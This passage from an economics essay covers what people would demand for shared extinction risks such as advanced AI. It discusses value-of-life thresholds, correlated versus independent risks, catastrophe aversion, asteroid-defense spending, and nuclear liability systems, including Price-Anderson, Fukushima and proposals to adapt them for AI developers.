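*Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) reports that estimates of risk aversion range from about 1 to more than 5. With *v* at 4.5, a risk aversion of 5 would put the threshold above which no sum is enough at about 5%, while a risk aversion of 1 would give no threshold. Researchers mostly get these estimates from choices about money, such as insurance and investments, and people may treat risks to their lives differently.

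We can also estimate the threshold from how the VSL changes with wealth. In the standard model, the VSL's elasticity with respect to wealth must exceed *g*. With constant risk aversion it equals *g* + 1/*v*, so if *g* is above 1, the threshold is 1/[(elasticity − 1) × *v*]. Most studies measure income instead of wealth and find an elasticity of 1 or less. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that *g* is below 1 and there is no threshold.

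Studies that follow a population over time find much higher elasticities. The VSL of American workers from 1940 to 1980 rose with an elasticity of 1.5 to 2, and surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3. With *v* at 4.5, elasticities of 1.5, 2 and 3 give thresholds of 44%, 22% and 11% respectively. These studies may overstate the effect of income, because attitudes to safety can change for other reasons while people get richer. The lower elasticities have a weakness too, since many come from surveys in which people barely noticed the size of the risk. Hammitt also notes that the elasticity need not be larger than *g* in a model where people can choose how much to work.

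The threshold also depends on how wealth is defined. Hammitt derived a formula for large changes in risk that holds the elasticity constant instead of *g*. He used it to calculate what people would pay for safety, but it also works for increases in danger. With $2.24 million of wealth and an elasticity of 3, the threshold is 10.5%, close to the figure above. If wealth is $60,000, roughly one year's household income, the threshold falls to 0.3%. Lifetime wealth seems the better choice for a lump sum, because people can save the money and spend it over many years. Using $60,000 also produces a result that Hammitt calls implausible. With an elasticity of 1, a household would spend more than $48,000 of its $60,000 to remove a 1% chance of death this year.

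The best evidence would come from asking people directly about large risks. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues recommend using risks measured in percentages, partly because people understand and remember a 1-in-100 chance better than a 1-in-1,000 chance. They have tested their method only on simulated answers and designed it to estimate an ordinary VSL, but a survey could use similar questions to see how fast the payment people want rises with the risk. With log utility, the American in the table wants 14 times as much for a 10% risk as for a 1% risk. With *g* at 2 the ratio is 21, and with *g* at 3 no sum is enough for the 10% risk. Researchers would have to keep people who answer "never" in the sample and ask them about smaller risks too, to separate those who refuse only above some level of risk from those who object to any such payment.

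Researchers can't ethically check the answers by offering money for a real 10% chance of death. Patients accept operations with about that risk, but they hope to gain health or years of life, and the threshold applies only to money. The American who would refuse any sum for a 20% chance of death might accept it for another 40 healthy years.

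## Whether it matters that everyone would die together

Suppose a developer could release either of two systems. One gives each of the world's eight billion people a separate 1% chance of dying. The other has a 1% chance of killing everybody and otherwise harms nobody. Economists call the separate risks independent and the shared risk correlated. With either system, each person faces the same danger and the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

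With separate risks, the death toll would almost certainly fall within 30,000 of 80 million, because chance variations average out across so many people. With the shared risk, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. Charles Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1% risk would be the same for both systems, because he prices extinction by adding up individual deaths. In his discussion of Jones, Lashkari questioned whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual.

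### One person's price

Someone who cares only about their own life and money has no reason to charge more for a risk of dying with everyone else than for an equal risk of dying alone. Most people also care about what happens to others, which could raise or lower their price.

If everyone died together, no heirs would be left to inherit the payment. This barely changes the price of a small risk but noticeably raises the price of a large one. The American with a risk aversion of 2 wanted $107,000 for a 1% risk of death and $2.24 million for a 10% risk, assuming no heirs. If people faced separate risks, her children would probably inherit the payment. If their enjoyment of it mattered half as much to her as her own, she would accept about $600 less for the 1% risk and $220,000 less for the 10% risk.

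Grief has the opposite effect. If she has a husband and two children, the separate 1% risks leave about a 3% chance that she survives and loses at least one of them, while the shared risk leaves none. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of four planes is defective. If they each take a different plane, one of them will die and three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all live. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together.

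People seem to feel similarly about money. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, people would pay more to insure against a loss that struck them separately than against one that struck others at the same time.

But a parent may also want somebody in the family to survive. The chance that the woman and both her children all die is one in a million if their risks are separate, and one in a hundred if the risk is shared. The American president and vice president similarly travel separately because the country needs one of them alive. So the woman might ask for less than $107,000 if she mainly dreads losing a child, and more if she mainly dreads that none of them will survive.

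### An insurance pool

If everyone bought $100,000 of life insurance, a premium of $1,000 each would cover the expected claims and raise $8 trillion in total. If each person's risk of dying were independent of everyone else's, claims would come to almost exactly that amount, and another 40 cents per person would cover nearly any excess.

With the shared risk, the pool would most likely owe nothing, but there is a 1% chance that it would owe $800 trillion with nobody left to pay or collect it. Because so many people would die at once, the pool would go bankrupt even if there were survivors. If the disaster killed half of humanity, the pool would owe $400 trillion, fifty times what it had collected, and each survivor would have to contribute $98,000 to cover the shortfall. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that the Maldives could fully insure against the sinking of its islands, for much the same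 reason.

Payment in advance avoids this problem. A developer that paid everyone in advance would know the total before it started, and correlation between the risks wouldn't change that total unless it changed the prices people asked. If the risks were separate, the developer could instead wait and compensate about 80 million families afterwards.

### Fairness and catastrophe

A government might care whether many deaths happen at once even if individuals don't. People are catastrophe averse if, for the same expected number of deaths, they prefer a less variable death toll, and catastrophe accepting if they prefer a more variable one.

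One way to express this is to count *d* deaths as *d*<sup>*γ*</sup> units of harm. If *γ* is 1, the two systems are equally bad, as in standard cost-benefit analysis. If *γ* is 1.1, the shared risk is about 1.6 times as bad as the separate risks, and if *γ* is 2, it is 100 times as bad.

Catastrophe aversion can put people in more danger. Suppose the developer could reduce the shared risk to 0.9%. Everyone who cared only about surviving would prefer that to a separate 1% risk. But a government with a *γ* of 1.1 would choose the separate risks, because it would count the shared risk as about 1.4 times as bad. The government would need a good reason to overrule them, such as a loss they hadn't considered.

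Trying to avoid many deaths at once can also conflict with fairness, as Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose one islander is certain to die and another is safe. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk would be fairer, and the expected number of deaths would still be one, but there would be a 25% chance that both die. Keeney proved that when risks are independent, making them more equal always makes the number of deaths more variable.

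The variance of the death toll, a measure of its spread, shows why. When risks are independent, the variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over everyone, where *p* is each person's chance of death. For the two islanders, it is 0 when one is certain to die and the other is safe, and 0.5 when each has a 0.5 chance of dying. For a given number of expected deaths, the variance is largest when everyone has the same *p*.

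Most large disasters don't strike people independently, so Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended the result to correlated risks. In their example, one person has a 50% chance of dying and another has a separate 25% chance, so there is a 12.5% chance that both die. A policy then gives each a 37.5% chance. If it also makes them always live or die together, the chance that both die triples to 37.5%. If it instead prevents them from ever dying together, that chance falls to zero, and the policy is both fairer and less catastrophic. Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe therefore holds only if the policy doesn't reduce the correlation too much. In this example, the conflict disappears if the correlation falls from zero to below about −0.07.

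New technology can easily increase the correlation between people's risks of death. Bernard and colleagues imagine a navigation system that narrows the gap in safety between good and bad drivers but has a software bug that could crash every car on the same day.

Bernard and colleagues prove that, for any given set of individual risks, the death toll is most catastrophic when people's deaths coincide as much as possible. A shared extinction risk is the extreme case. If everyone faces a 1% chance of death, the least catastrophic arrangement is a lottery that kills exactly 80 million people. Yet the shared risk is also equal, since everyone faces the same chance and meets the same fate. Someone who thinks it worse than the lottery can't object that it puts some people in more danger than others, though they could object that the developer's shareholders gain more from taking it.

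Regulators in several European countries limit how often an industry may have accidents of a given size. Suppose a rule allows an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, and halves the allowed frequency whenever the number of deaths doubles. It would allow human extinction once in 800 billion years. A catastrophe-averse regulator would set a stricter limit, but a 1% risk of extinction this decade would break either rule. Rheinberger and Treich think that such limits lack a good theoretical basis.

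### What people say in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. People were catastrophe accepting in 13 of them and catastrophe averse in three, and the other three were mixed.

One of the studies asked 222 people about the London Underground. 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. Perhaps people saw several accidents as a sign of negligence and one large accident as bad luck. In another study, people said that a safety planner should be held accountable for many small accidents but excused rare large ones as random.

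*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) asked 118 people whether it would be better to sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or to let all 100 face separate 1% risks of death. Of those asked, 100 chose the sacrifice. When other researchers repeated the study, however, 42 out of 53 people chose the separate risks.

The wording of a question can also reverse people's answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. When they said that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble that would save either everyone or nobody. When they described the same program as letting 400 people die, 78% chose the gamble. When a later study mentioned both the deaths and the survivors, 43% chose the certain program.

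Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the highest number was 200 million, or 2.5% of the people alive today. People may find it hard to feel much more horror at 10,000 deaths than at 1,000. A study of road accidents estimated *γ* at 0.84. At that value, a shared 1% risk of extinction would be less than half as bad as the separate risks. But applying this estimate to extinction would be unwise, because society survives a road accident and can bury the dead, compensate their families and repair the road.

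In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about extinction using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He thought the step from the second to the third was worse than the step from the first to the second, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future. In the researchers' version, the second outcome kills 80% of people.

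Most people disagreed. Among those who ranked the three outcomes as expected, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the last step was the bigger one. The British figure rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people that humanity could recover from near-extinction and have a long future, and to 77% when they said this future would be much better than the present. People seem to have thought mainly about the deaths unless the researchers mentioned what would come afterwards.

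But this is a demanding test. Killing 80% of people means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion. To agree with Parfit, someone must think that losing humanity's future is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought that loss was as bad as four billion deaths would disagree with him, but would still consider extinction 50% worse than the eight billion deaths alone. The survey therefore doesn't show that most people think extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves.

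### What extinction adds to the deaths

Everyone alive today will die eventually, even if humanity survives. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference from extinction seems to be that other people will survive them. A woman who dies in an ordinary accident leaves behind her children, her friends and whatever she was working on, all of which extinction would also destroy.

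The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that people depend much more than they realize on others living on after them, which he calls the "afterlife" in his lectures *The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012). He imagines that you will live a full life, but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. In a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody can have children any more, so humanity will slowly die out. Neither case shortens your life, but Scheffler thinks that many activities would seem pointless.

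According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Scheffler thinks medical research, political reform and protecting the environment would matter less to people who knew humanity would soon die out, and art, philosophy and the pleasures of food and sex might too. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people lose interest even in immediate pleasures, according to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. Scheffler thinks people also see themselves as looking after traditions that they hope to pass on.

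These attachments could raise someone's price for the shared risk. Suppose a scientist is working on a cure that will take 30 years. With separate 1% risks, her colleagues will almost certainly finish it if she dies. With the shared risk, there is a 1% chance that it never helps anyone, so she has more to lose. A developer could measure this by asking people to price both kinds of risk. The difference would be the extra money they want because everyone would die together.

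Future generations could matter far more. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, more than a million for each person now alive. If a charge on developers valued these lives at anything close to what a life is valued at today, it would stop any project with a measurable risk of extinction. But future people could never be paid, so they affect the payment to people alive today only as far as those people care about them. Jones's case for spending to reduce a 1% risk doesn't depend on future generations.

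Rheinberger and Treich describe how Richard Posner, an American judge, tried to price the extra loss. He deliberately raised the value of a life to $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction, then multiplied it by 12 billion people in 2100 to get a total cost of $336 quadrillion. At $28 million per life, a 1% risk would cost $280,000 per person instead of $100,000. But he could just as well have chosen $15 million or $50 million, since no market or survey measures how much to add for horror.

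### The view that extinction adds little

Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be much worse than the individual deaths it involves. People who are never born can't miss being alive, and nobody would be left to grieve. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, argues that there is so much suffering on Earth that the value of continued existence is an open question. *Who Cares?* (2021) argues that extinction matters, but acknowledges that other philosophers question this.

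Scheffler's critics accept that extinction would be a loss but doubt that knowing it was coming would make people's lives so much less meaningful. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that people would still care about comfort, pleasure and anything else they value for its own sake. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive in both the doomsday and infertility scenarios.

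The people Scheffler imagines also know for certain that humanity will end, whereas someone facing a 1% risk can expect their work to outlast them. If a superintelligence killed everyone without warning, nobody would live through the despair described in James's novel. Scheffler's argument therefore supports only a modest increase in the price of a small risk, and a larger one if Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% is right.

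People don't need to win the argument about the unborn to ask for more money when the risk is that everyone would die together. A scientist who wants her cure to reach patients in 2056 has a good enough reason to charge more for that shared risk. Someone with no such attachments might charge less.

### What asteroid defense implies about the price

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) looked at what governments spend to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone. Replying to Jones, she pointed out that he based his value of life on risks that strike people separately, such as car accidents, and on COVID-19, which could not have killed everyone. She thought asteroids were a better comparison.

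In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the nearby asteroids and comets 140 meters or more across by 2020, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflecting them began in 2015. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its path. The asteroid was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth. Chevalier estimates that the American program has cost $3 billion in total, and considers that a generous figure.

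She takes the yearly chance of an asteroid that could end civilization as 1 in 700,000, and the chance of one that could destroy a city as 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so its yearly risk is

1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million

Chevalier guesses that the program halved this risk. Over ten years, that removes a 12-in-a-million risk for each of 340 million Americans, which prevents about 4,100 expected deaths. Dividing $3 billion by 4,100 gives around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she uses as Jones's benchmark. If people valued their lives at that amount, a 1% risk would cost $7,500 per person instead of $75,000.

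The estimate assumes that every dollar bought the same amount of safety. If the first dollars did the most good, the last ones saved fewer lives each, and the government must have valued each life more highly than the estimate implies. Chevalier says the implied value would also rise if she counted future monitoring costs, or if the test had worked better than NASA expected when it decided to pay for it. She still thinks the spending was probably low.

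Her calculation also treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. If it killed a million people instead, the program would have prevented only about 2,400 expected deaths, and the value per life would rise to $1.2 million. The result depends even more on the guess that the program halved the danger. NASA has deflected an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, but it hasn't deflected one big enough to end civilization. If the program reduced the risk from the largest asteroids by 5% instead of 50%, the value per life would be about $12 million, well above Jones's benchmark.

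Other changes would lower the figure. Chevalier counts benefits only to Americans and only for ten years, although the program protects everybody and she assumes that its benefits are permanent. If we count all eight billion people, the largest asteroids alone imply a value of about $50,000 per life. The calculation is therefore weak evidence for any particular price.

Chevalier suggests several reasons why spending might be low. One is that people may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, and *Who Cares?* makes a similar suggestion about why politicians neglect global heating. But in a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't defend against asteroids, and 60% put asteroid defense at the top of the agency's priorities. These answers would be odd if people didn't mind extinction.

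Alternatively, people may care a great deal but not notice when a government spends too little, because they can't judge tiny probabilities. This seems more likely, since few voters could say whether a risk of 2 in a million a year justifies spending $300 million or $3 billion. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because even experts disagree about the odds.

Countries may also hope that others will pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, but its value of a statistical life is also about half as high, so it appears to underspend to a similar degree. Most other countries spend almost nothing. Hoping that others will pay may explain their low spending, but it doesn't explain America's very well, because the calculation already leaves out the benefits to foreigners and the United States could hardly have expected anyone else to pay for its protection.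 For AI, Chevalier worries that if rich countries slow down, others may take more risks to get ahead.

Governments don't neglect every global danger. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, hundreds of times what it spends on asteroids.

Even a perfect estimate from asteroid spending would be a poor guide to what a developer owes, because it would measure what taxpayers give up to reduce a natural danger, while the developer would be creating a new one. People who have a right not to be endangered can ask for their willingness to accept, which may be far higher. They keep that right even if their government spends too little on detecting asteroids.

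## What nuclear liability funds pay for

Nuclear power companies also run a small risk of causing more damage than they could pay for. Governments have worked on this problem for almost 70 years, and most of those with reactors require the owners to arrange money in advance for accident victims. A family that lives five miles from a reactor gets nothing from these arrangements if the reactor runs safely for 60 years.

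### The American layers

The United States set up its system with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Investors were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, so the act capped reactor owners' liability and required them to arrange funds to cover it up to that cap.

The first layer is ordinary insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires $500 million of liability cover for each site. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The law requires as much cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) explains, so the $500 million isn't an estimate of how bad an accident could be.

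Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident causes more than $500 million in damage. The owners of all the large reactors in the country must then share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool covers 95 reactors, including a closed unit in California, so it can raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the total for both layers to $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

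If damages exceed the cap, Congress has to decide whether victims need further help. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the act doesn't specify where the money for that help would come from.

In return for the cap, owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so residents don't have to prove that anyone was careless. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurance adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left, and some families returned what they hadn't spent. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, though the last lawsuits continued until 2003. No other accident has produced as many claims under the act. The first layer was more than enough to cover them, and the second has never been used.

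### Who would pay for a $50 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $50 billion of damage to the public.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Owners of the 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | 30% |
| The same owners, through the 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion | 1.5% |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $33.7 billion | 67.5% |

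The act limits the owners' payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so they would need almost seven years to pay in full. If Congress added nothing and a court divided the money in proportion to losses, a family that had lost a $100,000 house would get about $32,500.

The cap is higher if several reactors fail. For three reactors at one site, the Congressional Research Service puts the cap at $47.8 billion, because the second layer applies to each reactor. The same $50 billion of damage would then leave only $2.2 billion for Congress to consider.

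The company whose reactor failed would owe the pool no more per reactor than any other company. Its $166 million payment would cover a third of one percent of the damage. If the reactor had a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected damage would be $5 million a year, but the owner's expected payment to the pool would be only about $16,600. The pool therefore compensates victims but does little to discourage carelessness. The owner has much stronger reasons to be careful, because an accident would cost it a reactor worth billions and the NRC can shut down a plant that breaks the rules.

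### How other countries do it

Most Western European countries belong to the Paris Convention and the Brussels Convention that supplements it. Under these treaties, the operator pays first, then its government, and then all the member governments together. The Vienna Convention, which has members on several continents, originally let a country limit an operator's liability to $5 million at the 1963 gold price, or the value of about 143,000 ounces of gold. A revised version raised the minimum to 300 million SDRs (an SDR is a unit of account used by the International Monetary Fund, worth roughly $1.40). A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), adds an international fund to whatever each member country provides.

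The table is based on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), except for the American figure, which uses the NRC's count of reactors.

| Country | Treaties | Most the operators owe | Cover they must arrange | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris, Brussels | €700 million | €700 million | Government tops this up to €1.2 billion; member states add €300 million |
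| Germany | Paris, Brussels | No limit | €2.5 billion | Government funds up to €2.5 billion; member states add €300 million |
| Romania | Vienna, CSC | At least 300 million SDRs | Same amount | CSC fund of 118 million SDRs |
| Japan | CSC | No limit | ¥120 billion | Whatever parliament decides; CSC fund |
| United States | CSC | $16.3 billion | $16.3 billion | Whatever Congress decides; CSC fund |

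If a nuclear accident in France caused $50 billion in damage, €1.5 billion would be available for compensation, less than 4% of the total. The American system would cover about a third of the same damage, mainly because so many reactors contribute. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage adds little anywhere, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects only about $57 million from it for an accident in the United States.

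Germany and Japan set no limit on what an operator owes, but victims can't collect more than the operator has unless somebody else pays.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had unlimited liability for the damage. By the end of March 2026 it had paid ¥11.68 trillion (about $73 billion at 160 yen to the dollar), according to findings by Japan's Board of Audit reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). About ¥7.9 trillion went to residents and businesses, and the rest went on decontaminating land and storing the waste. TEPCO now expects the total to reach ¥13.76 trillion, up from the ¥12.32 trillion it expected in 2021.

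Hardly any of this money was in place before the accident. TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract, less than 2% of what it has paid out, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). It received another ¥11.5 trillion in grants from the Facilitation Corporation, which the state set up after the meltdowns.

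The state borrows to fund the grants and expects to recover the money in three ways. Japan's nuclear operators together pay ¥194.6 billion a year, of which TEPCO's share is ¥67.5 billion. TEPCO also pays an extra levy, which has ranged from zero, for a year when it lost money, to ¥230 billion. The corporation also hopes to make ¥4 trillion by selling its TEPCO shares. 日本時事新聞 reports that if this goes to plan, the state will have its money back by fiscal 2050. If the levy and the share price stay at their 2025 levels, it will take until fiscal 2065. Neither date accounts for the state's interest payments, which the auditors put at about ¥100 billion a year at recent rates.

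Even in the better case, TEPCO's own levies would repay only a third of the ¥15.4 trillion that the state has made available. Although TEPCO's liability is unlimited, taxpayers and the rest of the industry therefore pay most of the cost, much as they would under the American cap. The main difference is that Japanese victims have a legal right to full compensation.

Enforcing that right has been exhausting. In August 2026, more than 15 years after the accident, 176 people who had fled to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO. Their leader called the sum "far from enough" and said they accepted it because they could not endure any more (nuclear-news, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). Two weeks later, an Osaka court awarded about ¥90 million in a case where 221 evacuees had asked for ¥2.9 billion (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026).

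Shareholders also tried to make individual executives pay. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13 trillion, far more than they could own. A higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it thought the executives couldn't reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

### Why only the operator is liable

Suppose a faulty pump causes a meltdown. Under ordinary law, residents might sue the plant's owner, the company that made the pump, the engineers who installed it and perhaps the bank that financed the plant. The nuclear treaties make the operator alone liable, and American reactor owners must also take on all liability to the public. Residents then know whom to sue, and companies can sell parts to a power plant without risking bankruptcy.

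Insurers also prefer this arrangement. If ten companies involved in one reactor each bought $500 million of cover from the same insurers, a single accident could cost those insurers $5 billion, so they would offer each company much less. When only the operator can be liable, they can put everything they are prepared to lose into one policy.

The rule matters to lenders too. In 2026 Japan agreed to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but the $40 billion project ran into trouble because the Japanese side feared its lenders might be liable for a meltdown. American officials promised they wouldn't be, but according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), nobody had put that promise into legal terms, which could take months or years.

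The drawback is that the pump's maker has less reason to make a better pump. The operator can demand a warranty or buy from another maker, but this works only if the operator can tell a good pump from a bad one.

### Whether the cap is a hidden subsidy

Critics say that the American liability cap subsidizes nuclear power, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers, and that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might wait longer for money or get none.

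One way to measure the subsidy is to multiply the damage above the cap by the chance of the accident. The $50 billion accident exceeds the cap by $33.7 billion, so the subsidy is worth $3.4 million per reactor each year if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, or $340,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

A private insurer would charge more than this, because it would want to be paid for standing ready to lose $34 billion. The owner of a single-reactor site pays about $1.1 million a year for the first $500 million of cover. At that rate, the missing cover would cost $74 million a year, which is surely too much, since small accidents are far more likely than enormous ones. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy could be from 0.004 cents to almost a cent per kilowatt-hour.

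Published estimates of the subsidy also vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor each year, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. The difference is hard to settle because the estimates depend on how often the worst accidents happen, and there have been very few.

Part of the subsidy would remain even if Congress repealed the liability cap. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, a company with one plant and $5 billion in assets could not pay the other $45 billion. Repeal would change the company's behavior only if the law also required it to buy more insurance or raise more capital.

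### Copying the system for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that lawmakers should adapt the nuclear liability system for the most advanced AI models. The adapted system would cover what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been careful, and the law would cap the amount and require insurance.

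He defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. A cap set well above a developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would therefore make more money available than unlimited liability without insurance. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to more care, because developers can do only so much to prevent very rare disasters. They would build less AI instead. Someone who wants AI's benefits soon may see that as a drawback, but it would be the main advantage for Nate Soares, who would like the companies to pay or shut down.

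A $200 billion cap would still leave most of the risk uncovered. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, the developer and its insurers would pay only a fifth of it.

Compulsory insurance would also counter overconfidence. Suppose ten companies estimate the risk of the same project, with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10%. The company that estimates 0.1% will invest most eagerly and probably get furthest ahead. Trout calls this a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. Insurers tend to charge extra when a risk is uncertain, so even the most optimistic company would face a large premium.

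It is unclear who could supply $200 billion of cover, which is 400 times what American insurers offer for a nuclear site. An industry pool could make up the difference, but with five developers instead of 95 reactors, each would have to promise about $40 billion. The developers might also be unable to pay when victims needed the money. If one company's AI caused a catastrophe, governments might shut down its competitors' systems and customers might stop using them, which could wipe out the competitors' value. Japan's other nuclear operators had a similar problem when their own reactors went offline in the year after Fukushima.

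An earlier proposal would help people who couldn't win a lawsuit. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, point out that courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and that some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee. They suggest guarantee schemes like those that protect bank customers, with at least part of the money coming from the AI industry. Like nuclear insurance, these schemes would pay only after the harm.

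### Insurers as regulators

Trout's most ambitious claim is that insurers would make AI safer. In the nuclear industry, insurers' engineers inspect plants and recommend improvements. A separate mutual insurer covers damage to plant owners' property and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

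Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm overall only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. Suppose an uninsured developer would spend $50 million a year on safety, but would cut this to $30 million once insured. Insurance raises safety spending by $20 million if the insurer demands $70 million of precautions before renewing the policy, but lowers it by $10 million if the insurer demands only $40 million.

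The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases where insurers underpriced policies to attract customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information that might be used against them in court. Insurers may also hesitate to pay for safety research when their competitors can use the results for free.

Trout accepts that insurers often fail in these ways. He thinks they do best with catastrophes that harm bystanders, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. He thinks a useful market for AI catastrophe insurance probably won't appear on its own, and that a broad requirement to buy some insurance would do little good. He recommends a narrow requirement that would lead a few major developers to form a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer couldn't satisfy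 the requirement with an insurer it alone owned.

A single insurer wouldn't have to undercut competitors and would benefit from its own safety research, but it would still care only about the losses it might have to pay. American nuclear insurers can lose $500 million on a site's liability policy whether an accident does $500 million or $50 billion of damage. They therefore have good reason to prevent accidents, but very little reason to pay for measures that would only reduce the harm from a severe one.

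The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than it looks. No accident at an American reactor has exhausted the first layer of insurance, but NRC inspectors were monitoring the reactors the whole time, and Trout says the constant threat of regulation is one reason the industry policed itself well. AI has no regulator with comparable experience. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from an insurance mandate, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

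### Paying survivors, not people at risk

The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). At $1.5 million per site, their owners spend about $81 million a year on the first layer of insurance. This money goes to insurers and is roughly all that the liability system collects before an accident, because owners pay into the second layer only after one. Communities sometimes receive separate payments for hosting nuclear facilities, but the liability funds owe them nothing for being exposed to the danger.

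These systems came closest to paying for danger in Japan, where TEPCO compensated people who left home without an evacuation order. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows ¥447 billion paid on nearly two million of these claims, about ¥225,000 each. Even these payments came only after the reactors had released radiation, so someone who had moved away in 2010 for fear of the plant would have received nothing.

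Like any fund that compensates victims after a disaster, a liability fund would be worthless if humanity went extinct. If an AI killed 1% of humanity, a $200 billion fund would provide only $2,500 per death, assuming its members could still pay.

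## What happened when communities were paid to host nuclear waste

Governments looking for somewhere to bury nuclear waste have often offered money to whole towns before any waste arrives, whereas nuclear liability funds pay people only after an accident has harmed them. These offers are the closest real precedent for paying everyone at risk from AI in advance. They have sometimes made people less willing to accept the waste.

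### A Swiss village

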